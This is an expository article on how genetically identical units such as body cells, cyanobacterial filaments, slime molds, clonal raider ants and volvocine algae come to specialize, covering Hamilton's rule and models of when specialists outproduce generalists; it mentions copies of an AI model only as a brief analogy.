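# Specialization among genetically identical units: cells, clonal colonies, insect castes and copies of an AI model

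## What it means for identical units to divide labor

In a division of labor, the members of a cooperating group consistently do different tasks. This happens among bacteria, among the cells of a body, in colonies of ants, bees and termites, and in human firms. In some of these groups the members carry the same genes. A nerve cell and a liver cell in one person have the same DNA, as do the swimming and feeding units of a siphonophore, a floating colonial relative of the jellyfish. In a few ant species, the workers of a colony are close to perfect genetic copies. Running copies of one AI model resemble these groups in at least one respect, since every copy starts from the same learned numbers.

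Specialization in a human workshop is easy to explain, because people arrive with different skills and improve at whatever they practice. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, quote Adam Smith, who credited division of labor with an "increase of dexterity in every particular workman". A clone is a set of units descended from one ancestor by copying, so its members have no inborn differences in skill to build on. In Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*, the biologist Daniel Kronauer describes the natural expectation that similar individuals should be redundant and, if anything, should compete. Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, ask why selection would favor separate roles for individuals with the same body form.

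Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) show mathematically in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* that if some members of a group already do a job better than others, the group gains when they do more of it, even if extra effort brings diminishing returns. They expect such differences to matter less within a species, because division of labor first evolved mostly in groups of clones or close relatives that started out alike. They allow an exception for lasting differences in surroundings, such as when one cell sits at the rim of a clump and its twin sits in the middle.

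### The basic terms

A genome is the complete DNA of a cell or organism. Gene expression is the process by which a cell reads a gene and makes its product, usually a protein. A cell expresses only part of its genome at any time, so two cells with the same DNA can look and act differently. A unit's phenotype is what it is and does, as opposed to the genes it carries. When units with the same genes take on different phenotypes, the process is called differentiation. A generalist does all the tasks in its group, while a specialist does one or a few.

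When units divide the task of reproduction, the cells that can found the next generation are called germ cells, and the rest of the body, which cannot, is called soma. The proportion of soma varies widely. West and Cooper, in *Division of labour in microorganisms*, report that soma makes up over 99 percent of the cells in *Volvox*, a green alga that lives as a hollow ball of cells. In the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*, starving amoebae crowd together and build a stalk topped with spores, and about 20 percent of the cells die as stalk.

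A zooid is one of the connected animal-like units of a colonial animal such as a siphonophore or a coral. In an insect society, a caste is a group of members that specialize long-term in reproduction, defense or other work, such as termite queens and soldiers. Many social insects also specialize temporarily, typically nursing the brood when young and foraging when old.

### How to recognize division of labor

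Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, define division of labor as variation between individuals in the tasks they perform that is nonrandom and consistent over time. They filmed ants and computed how widely each one roamed, because an ant that stays close to the larvae is mostly nursing and one that wanders is mostly foraging or carrying out waste. They measured variation as the standard deviation of roaming across a colony. To measure consistency, they ranked the ants by roaming on each day and correlated the ranks on consecutive days. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same, around 0 if one day's order is unrelated to the next, and −1 if the order reverses.

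A made-up colony of four ants shows why both the spread between ants and the rank correlation between days are necessary. On Monday the ants spend 8, 5, 2 and 1 hours outside the nest. If the same ants, in the same order, spend 7, 6, 2 and 1 hours outside on Tuesday, the rank correlation is 1 and the colony has foragers and nurses. If they instead spend 2, 8, 1 and 5 hours outside on Tuesday, the spread is the same as on Monday, but the rank correlation is 0 and no ant has a role. Ranks can also hold steady for weeks while the ants differ by only a few minutes a day, which is hardly specialization either.

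Researchers disagree about how long individuals must keep to their tasks for a group to count as dividing labor. Some who study social insects have required persistent specialization. West and Cooper reject this requirement and count cells that switch between tasks at different times, as long as the cells cooperate.

They are strict about the cooperation, though, and require that individuals do different tasks, that some of the tasks benefit others, and that the division benefit everyone involved, counting the offspring of relatives as well as one's own. Plenty of variation within clones doesn't meet this definition. In a growing culture of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a fraction of the cells stop growing for a time and can survive a dose of antibiotic that kills the rest. The usual explanation is bet-hedging, in which a lineage produces several phenotypes because the environment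 is unpredictable. The dormant cells do no work for the growing ones, so this is not division of labor under the definition.

*Salmonella* in the gut meets the definition of division of labor. Some cells invade the gut wall and trigger inflammation that eliminates competing bacteria. The immune system kills the invaders, but their relatives in the gut cavity benefit. Experiments with different strains, grown apart and together, provide evidence that the trait is cooperative. A mutant strain that lacks the invading phenotype cannot spread within hosts when it is alone, but it becomes more common when it shares a host with the normal strain, because it benefits from the inflammation without losing invading cells to the immune system.

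*Mutualism and division of labour* treats division of labor as a measurable trait of a group and leaves open whether it benefits the group, since roles can emerge spontaneously or through coercion. This distinction is useful because tracking data can establish that ants have roles, but establishing that those roles benefit the colony requires a separate measurement of survival or reproduction.

### Why specialization pays, and how units come to differ

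An explanation of why natural selection favors specialization is often mistaken for an explanation of how units with the same genes come to differ, and vice versa. Selection favors specialization because of its effect on the group's success, whereas the units come to differ through processes inside and between them.

Some cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, grow as filaments of connected cells that illustrate the difference between why units divide labor and how each unit gets its role. In *Anabaena*, most cells photosynthesize, while a few become heterocysts, which turn nitrogen gas into ammonia for the rest. The standard explanation of why this helps is that photosynthesis gives off oxygen, which quickly destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so one cell does both jobs badly. Which cells become heterocysts depends on small signaling proteins that cells export to their neighbors.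 These signals produce a heterocyst at fairly regular intervals, roughly every 4 to 15 cells depending on the species. The signaling doesn't explain what the filament gains from dividing the jobs, and the chemistry would be the same if cells took their roles at random. West and Cooper point out that nobody has yet tested the chemical explanation directly by experimentally changing how far cells divide the two jobs.

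*The evolution of mechanisms to produce phenotypic heterogeneity in microorganisms* (Cooper, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes coordinated, random and genetic ways of allocating roles. In coordinated allocation, a signal or cue determines which unit takes which role, as in *Anabaena*. In random allocation, a cell's gene network amplifies chance fluctuations in the cell's chemistry until the cell commits to one role. This is how *Salmonella* cells come to invade or stay put. In genetic allocation, units with different genes tend toward different jobs, so it is unavailable in a clone except where new mutations arise.

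### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

A stalk cell leaves no descendants, so it is not obvious how genes that cause cells to become stalk can persist. The answer depends on who else carries the genes. Relatedness, written *r*, expresses how much likelier than chance two individuals are to share a gene. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*),

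where *Q* is the probability that the two individuals carry identical copies of the gene and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. If random pairs match 20 percent of the time and a particular kind of pair matches 60 percent of the time, then *r* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2, the value for ordinary full siblings. Members of a clone always match, so for them *r* = 1, however common the gene is. Mixing lowers the figure. In the model that Liu, West and Cooper (2021) set out in *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms*, a group that grows from several unrelated founder cells in equal shares has an average relatedness of one divided by the number of founders. One founder gives 1, and four give 1/4.

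The biologist William D. Hamilton used relatedness to state when costly help can spread. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors a helping behavior if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to those it helps, both in terms of reproduction. Suppose that a cell which becomes stalk gives up 2 expected descendants and that its presence in the stalk adds 3 to the total its neighbors leave. Among members of a clone, 1 × 3 = 3, which exceeds 2, and the behavior spreads. With *r* = 3/4 the left side is 2.25, still enough. Among ordinary full siblings it is 1.5, and selection works against the behavior. The break-even relatedness is *c*/*b*, here 2/3. Real slime molds are well clear of it on these invented numbers: West and Cooper report an average relatedness of 0.98 within fruiting bodies of *D. discoideum*.

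Members of a clone have *r* = 1, so Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. Help can therefore spread whenever it raises the clone's total output, whichever members provide it. This removes one obstacle to specialization, conflict over who has to help. But *r* = 1 also holds in a clone of generalists, so relatedness alone doesn't determine whether specialists would raise the total.

Hamilton's original derivation of his rule assumed that costs and benefits simply add up, as Okasha and Martens (2016) explain in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*. This is a particular problem for division of labor, because the value of one more stalk cell surely depends on how many there are already. Later versions of the rule remain exact in such cases by redefining *b* and *c* as statistical averages over the population, though biologists and philosophers still argue over whether those averages measure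 causes. The simple form is good enough for a rough comparison of clones with siblings.

### How alike the units are

Most ant and bee colonies are not clones, although people often take them to be. Lacy, Châline and Kronauer (2026) note in *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant* that in the typical ant species, queens mate and reproduce, while workers do the other tasks and lay few or no eggs. The workers have a mother and a father, as human children do, but one peculiarity raises their relatedness.

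Female ants, bees and wasps have two sets of chromosomes and males have one. A father therefore passes his whole genome to every daughter, so sisters with the same father match completely on the paternal half of their genome and, on average, on half of the maternal half. Their relatedness is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the queen mates with *n* males who father equal shares of her daughters, average relatedness falls to 1/4 + 1/(2*n*), which is 1/2 for two fathers and 0.30 for ten. Honeybee queens mate with many males. According to Psalti, Gohlke and Libbrecht (2021), in *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants*, many insect societies have evolved ways of lowering relatedness within the colony, which suggests that genetic variety has benefits.

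| Group | How the units arise | Relatedness (*r*) | Other differences between units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal body | Cell division from one fertilized egg | 1, apart from new mutations | Position in the embryo |
| Siphonophore zooids | Budding within a colony that grew from one fertilized egg | 1, apart from new mutations | Position along the colony |
| Soldier aphids and their sisters | Unfertilized eggs of one founding female's line | 1 within the clone; lower on average if outsiders move in | Age, stage of growth |
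| Clonal raider ants | Unfertilized eggs laid by workers | Very close to 1 within a clonal line | Age, body size |
| Honeybee workers, one father | Fertilized eggs of one queen | 3/4 | Genes, age |
| Honeybee workers, ten fathers | Fertilized eggs of one queen | 0.30 on average | Genes (more so), age |

Workers within a single line of the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, are near-copies of one another, although their eggs form by a route that ought to make daughters differ from their mothers. The eggs go through meiosis, the cell division that reshuffles chromosomes, and then restore the double set by fusing two of its products. If the reshuffled pieces were passed on at random, nearly every daughter should inherit two identical copies of some stretch of chromosome where her mother had two different ones. Lacy, Hart and Kronauer (2024), in *Co-inheritance of recombined chromatids maintains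 heterozygosity in a parthenogenetic ant*, found no such stretch in any of 15 offspring, because the reshuffled pieces are inherited together and the daughter ends up with both of her mother's versions. With a sample of 15, they could have missed a true rate as high as one in five. The species also reproduces sexually on rare occasions. Lacy and colleagues (2026) traced one line, from a colony collected in Taiwan, to a mating between two other clonal lines, probably within the past few hundred years.

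Honeybees and most ants are poor tests of the puzzle this section began with. Workers in one colony can have different fathers, and Ulrich and colleagues cite several studies in which daughters of different fathers tend toward different tasks, so the difference between a forager and a nurse may be partly genetic. Body cells and siphonophore zooids don't have that problem, and they clearly show that one genome can produce very different specialists. But the way they develop evolved over a long time, and most of the units cannot live alone, so they are weak evidence for how division of labor starts among equals. Soldier aphids are good evidence when the observer has checked that the colony is one clone.

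The raider ants come closest to being identical units that divide labor. *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* describes colony members that look much alike and can each perform every task, including reproduction. Even so, ants with the same genes can differ. A few percent of workers in an ordinary colony are larger than the rest and have more egg tubes in their ovaries, and ants of different ages behave differently, so an experimenter has to control age and monitor size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, picked 77-day-old ants of one clonal line at random from a single stock colony. These ants still differed in how readily they stung an intruder, and the differences were fairly consistent across trials.

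## When specialists outproduce generalists

Helping spreads in a clone whenever it raises total output, so specialists should replace generalists when a group with specialists leaves more descendants than a group of the same size in which every unit does everything. In most of the theory, this comparison involves only two tasks: helping, which soma cells do, and reproducing, which germ cells do.

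### The standard model

Each cell divides one unit of effort, putting a share *z* into helping the group and the rest, 1 − *z*, into reproducing. Helping can mean beating the whip-like threads that keep an algal colony afloat, or capturing nitrogen for a filament of bacteria. The cell's fecundity, *F*, is the number of offspring it can expect if it survives to maturity, and falls as the cell helps more. Its viability, *V*, is its chance of surviving that long, and rises with the help the cell receives, including any help it keeps for itself.

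A cell's expected reproduction is *F* × *V*, because a fertile cell that dies early leaves no offspring, and neither does a long-lived cell that never reproduces. The fitness of the group, *W*, is the sum of *F* × *V* over all its cells. If *h* helpers each put effort *x* into helping, and *k* reproducers each put in a smaller effort *y*, then

*W* = *h* × *F*(*x*) × *V*₁ + *k* × *F*(*y*) × *V*₂,

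where *V*₁ is the viability of a helper and *V*₂ that of a reproducer. In a group of generalists, *x* and *y* are equal.

Cooper and colleagues begin with clonal groups of generalists, in which every cell helps at the same level and no other uniform level does better. They then introduce a mutant strain whose cells divide into helpers and reproducers. If the mutant groups have a higher *W*, natural selection favors division of labor.

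Whether specialists outproduce generalists depends on how help increases with effort. A convenient formula is *H* = *z*^α, where *H* is the amount of help, *z* is the effort, and α sets the shape of the returns. Doubling the effort gives four times the help when α = 2 (accelerating returns), twice the help when α = 1 (linear returns), and only about 1.4 times the help when α = 1/2 (diminishing returns).

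In earlier models, including Michod's from 2006 and Cooper and West's from 2018, selection favors specialists only if returns accelerate. For example, in a group that pools its help and shares it equally, all cells have the same viability. *W* is then the group's total fecundity times that viability, so only the totals matter, not which cell did what. If returns are linear, one full-time helper and one full-time reproducer produce the same totals as two cells that each split their effort evenly between the tasks. If returns to helping diminish, the first bit of a cell's effort is the most productive, so two half-time helpers produce more help than one full-time helper. Specialists achieve a higher *W* than generalists only if returns accelerate, for instance because a task takes a lot of effort to start or interferes with the other task.

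### A worked example with two cells

In a hypothetical pair of cells, each cell spends a share *z* of its effort on helping. Its fecundity is 1 − *z*, the help it gives is *z*^α, and its viability equals the help it receives. Two generalists give and receive the same amount of help, so their combined score is 2 × (1 − *z*) × *z*^α. This is highest when *z* = α/(1 + α), which is two-thirds when α = 2, half when α = 1 and one-third when α = 1/2.

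In a specialized pair, one cell only helps, producing one unit of help, and the other only reproduces, with a fecundity of 1. The reproducer survives only through the help it receives. If the two cells share the help equally, the reproducer gets half a unit and the pair scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. If the reproducer gets all of it, the pair scores 1.

| Returns to helping | Best generalist pair | Helper and reproducer, help shared equally | Helper and reproducer, all help to the partner | Each cell picks a role by coin toss, all help to the partner |
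|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (α = 2) | 0.296 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Diminishing (α = 1/2) | 0.770 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal sharing, specialists outproduce generalists when returns accelerate, match them when returns are linear and produce less when returns diminish, as the older theory predicts. When the helper gives everything to its partner, specialists outproduce generalists in all three cases.

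Under diminishing returns, the specialists have higher fitness even though they produce less of everything. With α = 1/2, the two generalists together make 1.15 units of help and have a fecundity of 1.33, while the specialists make 1 unit of help and have a fecundity of 1. But a cell's fitness is its fecundity times its viability. Each generalist has a fecundity of 0.67 and a viability of 0.58, so its fitness is 0.385 and the pair's is 0.770. The specialized pair has all its fecundity and viability in one cell, which gives a fitness of 1 × 1 = 1.

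The coin toss takes most of this advantage away. Half the time the two cells land on different roles and score 1. A quarter of the time both become helpers and neither reproduces, and another quarter both become reproducers and neither survives. The expected score is 0.5, which beats the generalists' score when returns accelerate, ties when returns are linear, and loses when returns diminish.

### Three routes to specialization

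Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner (2012), in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor*, developed a general method for finding out when selection favors specialists, and Cooper and colleagues applied it to helping and reproducing. The method starts from generalists and makes two small changes. Would-be helpers change their helping effort by Δ*x*, and would-be reproducers change theirs by Δ*y*, where Δ*x* is the larger of the two. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slopes and curvatures, then gives

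change in *W* ≈ *A*Δ*x* + *B*Δ*y* + ½*C*Δ*x*² + ½*D*Δ*y*² + *E*Δ*x*Δ*y*.

*A* and *B* are slopes that measure how fast group fitness changes when only the helpers, or only the reproducers, help a little more. *C* and *D* measure whether those slopes steepen or flatten as one class changes further on its own. *E* measures how a change by one class alters the group's gain from a change by the other. Division of labor can evolve if some pair of small changes makes the sum positive, which can happen in three ways.

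Accelerating returns are the classic way for specialists to outproduce generalists, because they can make *C* or *D* positive. The group then gains when one class specializes, even if the other doesn't change. A cell that helps more improves its own survival but lowers its fecundity, so its survival adds less to the group's reproduction. This makes *C* negative whenever the cell keeps some of its help and returns are linear, so returns have to accelerate fast enough to overcome the effect. If both classes change together, the last term can make up the shortfall, which is why any α above 1 is enough for the pair that shares equally.

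The second way depends on prior differences between units. If some cells can provide more help than others for the same loss of fecundity, *A* and *B* are not zero. At the generalists' best level of help, the group gains nothing if everyone helps slightly more. So if *A* is positive, *B* is equally negative, and the group gains when the first class helps more and the second less. Slopes outweigh curvatures when changes are small, so specialists can outproduce generalists this way even under diminishing returns.

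Reciprocal specialization, the third way, depends on *E*. When returns are linear and all help goes to the partner, a pair of generalist cells with *z* = 0.5 scores 0.5. If one cell raises its helping to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.5, the score is still 0.5. If one rises to 0.6 while the other drops to 0.4, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Neither change raises the score alone, but together they do, because the extra help reaches a cell that now has more offspring to save. With linear returns, reciprocal specialization can raise the score if reproducers gain more from a helper's effort than from the same effort of their own.

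The two changes can arise in separate mutations. Cooper and colleagues note that a slightly harmful mutation in one class can spread by chance, and that selection then favors the matching change in the other class more strongly than it favors reversing the first.

Reciprocal specialization also depends on the assumption that fecundity and viability multiply. Cooper and colleagues find that if the benefits of help instead add to a cell's output, reciprocal specialization requires the efforts of helpers and reproducers to interfere with each other, so that help from one class is worth more when the other helps less.

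### Specialists under diminishing returns

In *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) challenged the claim that specialization needs accelerating returns. They modeled clonal groups in which cells share viability only with the cells they touch and do not share fecundity. They argue that cells cannot pool reproduction because a cell that must double in length before dividing cannot combine half an elongation with half of another cell's. In their model, α applies to both tasks.

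Their simplest example is a ring of four cells. Each cell divides the viability it produces equally among itself and its two neighbors. With linear returns, four generalists score 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring, each reproducer gets a third of a unit from the helper on either side, and the group scores 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. With α = 0.9, where returns diminish slightly, the generalists score 1.15 and the specialists still score 1.33.

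A ring that shares this way favors at least some specialization whenever α is above 0.75. Complete specialists beat complete generalists once α passes about 0.79, and between those values partial specialization does best. In a fully connected group, where every cell shares with every other, Yanni and colleagues found that specialization evolved only with α above 1, as the older theory predicts.

They then simulated groups that evolved for 1,000 generations under a range of values for α and for how much cells share, and the results agreed with the calculations. They also tried randomly connected networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 cells. Specialists could outproduce generalists under diminishing returns in most of these networks, except where cells were connected to almost none of the others or to nearly all of them. Yanni and colleagues obtained similar results for open filaments and branching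 trees, which favor specialization more strongly as they grow, up to a few tens of cells.

The two-cell example illustrates their explanation. Diminishing returns guarantee that generalists produce more viability and more fecundity in total, but selection acts on the product of the two within each cell. Sparse connections help because a reproducer in a filament can have helpers on both sides, so little help goes to cells that don't benefit from it.

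Cooper and colleagues accept that specialists can outproduce generalists without accelerating returns, but argue that group structure favors specialization through more than one mechanism. In a branching group, the cause is that cells already differ in how many neighbors they have. Suppose that cells with three neighbors alternate with cells that have two, and that each cell shares half its help equally among its neighbors. If every cell produces one unit of help, those with three neighbors end up with 1.25 units and those with two end up with 0.83. Fecundity is worth more in cells with more help, so selection pushes the three-neighbor cells toward reproducing and the others toward helping. This happens with any amount of sharing, in every structure where some cells have more neighbors than others.

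In a filament each cell has two neighbors, ignoring the ends, so position gives no cell an advantage, and division of labor comes from reciprocal specialization. This requires cells to give away a large enough fraction of their help, λ. With linear returns, division of labor can evolve if λ is above 1/2, which means a helper gives its neighbors more than it keeps. The two-cell example shows why. If one cell raises its effort by a small amount δ and the other lowers its effort by δ, the score changes by (4λ − 2) × δ², which is positive only if λ exceeds 1/2. Diminishing returns raise the threshold, to 3/4 when α = 1/2 in the formula for help.

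Cooper and colleagues also found that special structures are unnecessary. In a well-mixed group of *n* identical cells with linear returns, reciprocal specialization can evolve if λ is above (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is the fraction a cell gives away when it shares its help equally among all cells, including itself. The other members must therefore, on average, each get more from a helper than the helper keeps. This requirement is stricter in larger groups, with a threshold of 0.9 for 10 cells and 0.99 for 100.

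Both thresholds follow from one condition, which holds for linear returns and for groups in which every cell has the same number of neighbors, *d*:

λμ > *d*.

Here μ measures how cleanly the group splits into two classes whose members mostly neighbor the other class. If each cell is assigned a number, μ is the largest possible ratio of the sum of the squared differences between neighbors to the sum of the squared numbers. (This is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix.) In the ring of four, labeling alternate cells +1 and −1 gives the largest ratio. Each of the four neighboring pairs then differs by 2, so the squared differences add up to 16 and μ is 16/4 = 4. Since *d* is 2, λ must exceed 2/4 = 1/2. In a well-mixed group, *d* is *n* − 1 and μ is *n*, so λ must exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*. When returns are linear, specialists in any group of this kind can outproduce generalists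 only if cells give away more than half their help, because μ is never more than 2*d*.

The condition fails when cells differ in their number of neighbors. In their published exchange with Cooper and colleagues, reviewers imagined 1,000 body cells that each touch only one central germ cell. Complete specialists would outproduce generalists in this group once cells gave away about a quarter of their help. Cooper and colleagues replied that such a group specializes through prior differences between cells, which the condition was not meant to cover.

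Cooper and colleagues say their result for well-mixed groups directly contradicts that of Yanni and colleagues. Peter Yunker, who co-authored the earlier paper and reviewed the later one, objected that models with different assumptions can make different predictions without disagreeing. He is right about the mathematics. In the model by Yanni and colleagues, a cell always counts itself among those it shares with, so the maximum λ in a fully connected group is (*n* − 1)/*n*. In the ring of four, λ is 2/3, above the 1/2 that Cooper and colleagues require. With linear returns, the two models give the same answer wherever both apply.

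Cooper and colleagues offer examples of cells that give others more than they keep. The stalk of a slime mold helps spores disperse but does nothing for the stalk cells, so λ is 1. λ is also 1 for the *Salmonella* cells that die while provoking inflammation. In cyanobacteria, reproducing cells may absorb more of the captured nitrogen than the cells that captured it, because growth and division need a lot of energy.

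Yunker also pointed out a problem with generous sharing. A cell that gives away all its viability should be dead, and so unable to help. Cooper and colleagues answer that helping in their model, as in earlier ones, happens only once, shortly before reproduction. They concede that helpers with low viability might in reality provide less help over the life of the group, which could shrink the gains from both prior differences and reciprocal specialization. This is a serious limitation for any organism whose body cells have to work for a long time.

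Another restriction applies to groups that survive or die as a whole. Volvocine algae, the family that includes *Volvox*, need cells with beating flagella to keep the colony at the right depth for light, and if the colony sinks, every cell sinks with it. Cooper and colleagues show that reciprocal specialization is impossible when all members have the same viability, because helpers cannot direct the benefit toward reproducers. Accelerating returns and prior differences are then the remaining possible causes of specialization.

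### Who takes which role

The examples so far depend on specialists being in the right places. In the alternating ring, each helper sits between two reproducers, and in a branching group, the cells at the junctions are the ones that reproduce. Cooper and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with cells that pick roles at random. In every structure, including filaments, branching groups and well-mixed groups, division of labor then evolved only if returns accelerated.

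With linear returns the reason fits in one line. If *m* is the average effort that cells put into helping and *s*² is the variance, or spread, of that effort from cell to cell, the expected score per cell is

*m*(1 − *m*) − (1 − λ)*s*².

The second term is zero for generalists because they have no spread. Random specialists have a spread, so they do worse than generalists whenever cells keep any of their own help. If cells keep none, the two tie, as in the coin-toss example. The formula doesn't include the group's structure, because a cell that ignores its neighbors' roles can't take advantage of which cells are its neighbors.

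Cooper and colleagues conclude that division of labor without accelerating returns needs some form of coordination. They doubt that structure alone often started division of labor, since cells would have little use for coordinating signals before they had roles to divide. Kramer and Kümmerli, in an independent commentary, consider this the important caveat. Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, lists lack of coordination among the constraints on the first bees and wasps that divided egg-laying from foraging, before they differed in body form.

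Reviewers asked how good the coordination has to be, but Cooper and colleagues left the question open, saying only that an imperfect allocation may be enough. In the two-cell example, the expected score of specialists who give all their help away equals the probability that the two cells take different roles. For specialists to outproduce generalists under linear returns, that probability must exceed 0.5, the value for coin tosses, so any improvement on chance is enough. Under diminishing returns with α = 1/2, it must exceed 0.77, which requires a fairly reliable mechanism.

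A calculation by Yanni and colleagues gives a similar result for large groups. If returns are linear, cells share as much as the model allows, and half the cells are reproducers, specialists outproduce generalists only when the fraction of a reproducer's neighbors that are helpers exceeds (*c* + 1)/(2*c*), where *c* is the number of neighbors each cell has. That threshold is 3/4 for two neighbors and 5/8 for four. Random placement gives 1/2, which is never enough, so the paper, which argues for the importance of structure, also implies that some patterning is needed. The pattern can be far from perfect, though, since with two neighbors per cell just under a quarter of a reproducer's neighbors can be other reproducers.

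Such loose patterning does not require elaborate signals. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a cell could respond to the local concentration of some resource or to its number of neighbors, which is the information a branching group needs. They want each such case justified and modeled separately, including any fitness lost by using the cue. They ask for less proof of accelerating returns because those can follow from physics and chemistry without a prior adaptation. Yunker responded that the order in which patterning and division of labor evolved is an assumption. That seems fair, since nobody had reconstructed the order for the organisms in question.

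### What biologists have measured

The evidence is strongest for the sparse structures. Yanni and colleagues point to 1.2-billion-year-old fossils of red algae that grew as filaments, and to yeast that readily evolves into branching clusters in the laboratory. Complex multicellular life arose separately in at least five lineages (animals, land plants, brown algae, red algae and fungi), and in all of them except animals, cells stay permanently attached after they divide. This evidence establishes that sparse groups were common, but not how much their cells shared or what shape their returns had, and the model needs both.

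Kramer and Kümmerli wrote in late 2021 that it was unclear whether any real organism divides labor without accelerating returns. Cyanobacteria form filaments that look like the ring in the model, and their cells signal to one another, but Cooper and colleagues still think their division of labor more likely began with accelerating returns, because photosynthesis and nitrogen capture interfere with each other so much. If so, the signals evolved later and improved a division of labor that was already beneficial.

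*Salmonella* cells share extensively, as reciprocal specialization requires, but they take roles at random. If the model's assumptions hold for the bacterium, its division of labor must depend on accelerating returns, a prediction that an experiment could test.

Cooper and colleagues propose experiments on microbes in which researchers can genetically alter the helpers and reproducers and grow them together in chosen mixtures. To detect accelerating returns, they would set the helpers' cooperation to at least three levels, since two points cannot show a curve, and do the same for the reproducers' reproduction. To detect prior differences, they would raise cooperation in each class separately and compare the effects on the group. To detect reciprocal specialization, they would vary both classes in every combination and look for an interaction between the two and at least one combination that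 outperforms a group of uniform cooperators.

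## Why doing one job can pay better than doing two

Cooper and colleagues trace accelerating returns to two general causes, interference between tasks and the resources a task uses before it yields any benefit. Experiments with self-replicating computer programs point to two more, the losses from switching tasks and the damage some work does to the individual doing it. All four can favor specialists in a group whose members start out equally good at everything.

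### Tasks that interfere with each other

Filamentous cyanobacteria are the textbook example of interference. They capture nitrogen with nitrogenase, an enzyme that passes electrons along clusters of iron and sulfur atoms, and oxygen destroys these clusters. *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* (Mrnjavac, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2024) reviews measurements of how fast the clusters break down. In the soil bacterium *Azotobacter*, air destroys half the clusters in one of the enzyme's two proteins within 30 to 60 seconds, and half of those in the other within 5 to 10 minutes. The damage is permanent, so the cell has to make new enzyme.

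In *Plectonema*, a cyanobacterium with no special protection for its nitrogenase, 1 percent oxygen in the surrounding gas cuts the enzyme's activity by 41 percent, 2 percent cuts it by 71 percent, and 10 percent stops it. Air is about 21 percent oxygen, so a cell that kept out half the oxygen would gain nothing, and one that kept out nine-tenths would still lose about 70 percent of the activity. If each further reduction takes about the same effort, the return on that effort accelerates steeply.

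A heterocyst, the nitrogen-capturing cell of filamentous cyanobacteria, specializes almost completely. According to *Metalloproteins in the Biology of Heterocysts*, it shuts down the part of photosynthesis that makes oxygen, stops turning carbon dioxide into sugar, and respires heavily, which uses up oxygen that leaks in. It also has an envelope that gases cross slowly. The ordinary cells beside it go on photosynthesizing and trade carbon for its nitrogen. Mutants that cannot make the envelope's fatty layers still form heterocysts, but these fail to protect the nitrogen-capturing enzyme from oxygen.

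Mrnjavac and colleagues argue that heterocysts evolved to protect nitrogenase from oxygen in the surroundings, rather than from the filament's own oxygen, as the standard explanation holds. They point out that a cyanobacterium's photosynthesis produces an oxygen concentration inside the cell of only 25 to 250 nanomolar, about a hundredth of what inhibits the enzyme. The oldest fossil heterocysts are 418 million years old, some 2 billion years younger than the first rise of oxygen. They date from a time when oxygen in the air was climbing toward its present level.

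The fossil argument is open to doubt because much older rocks contain what may be resting spores of the same lineages, and the heterocysts may be missing from the record. The argument from concentrations is strong for ordinary cells but weaker for heterocysts, because an envelope that keeps oxygen out would presumably also trap any oxygen the cell made. On either view, a cell that captures nitrogen in air needs an almost oxygen-free interior, and the changes that achieve this leave it dependent on its neighbors for carbon.

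Two jobs that interfere with each other don't necessarily require specialists, because one cell can do them at different times. Single-celled cyanobacteria such as *Cyanothece* photosynthesize by day and capture nitrogen at night, when heavy respiration clears oxygen from the cell. *Trichodesmium*, which grows in bundles of filaments, stores carbohydrate in the early daylight hours and switches to capturing nitrogen around midday. Biologists used to think the cells in the middle of a bundle specialized in nitrogen, but the newer view is that many or all of the cells take turns. Specialists therefore have to outproduce cells that alternate as well as cells that do both jobs at once.

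Researchers have measured the interference in these bacteria but only inferred the advantage of specializing. The division may also be less strict than textbooks describe. *Vegetative cells may perform nitrogen fixation function under nitrogen deprivation* suggests, based on gene expression, that ordinary cells may capture some nitrogen too, though gene expression alone cannot show that the enzyme works there. The explanation doesn't require the cells to differ in skill at the start, because heterocysts develop from ordinary cells and become good at capturing nitrogen by rebuilding themselves.

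### Swimming, dividing and growing

In *Volvox* and its relatives, the volvocine algae, swimming mechanically interferes with cell division. A swimming cell anchors its flagella in organelles called basal bodies. According to *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms*, the same organelles serve as centrioles when the cell divides, so a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time. This conflict is serious for small algae in open water, which swim to find nutrients, escape predators and avoid sinking.

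Cells in small species do the two jobs at different times. Gao, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, describe this as the strategy of primitive species, from which permanent body cells had to evolve. *Analysis of motility in multicellular Chlamydomonas reinhardtii evolved under predation* notes that in these algae, large colonies always contain both body cells and reproductive cells, while small ones typically consist of cells that do both jobs. The counts below come mostly from *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity*.

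| Species | Cells in a colony | Reproductive cells | Do the reproductive cells swim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* | 32 or 64 | 30 or 60 | Yes, until they start to divide |
| *Pleodorina californica* | 128 | More than 70 | Yes, until they start to divide |
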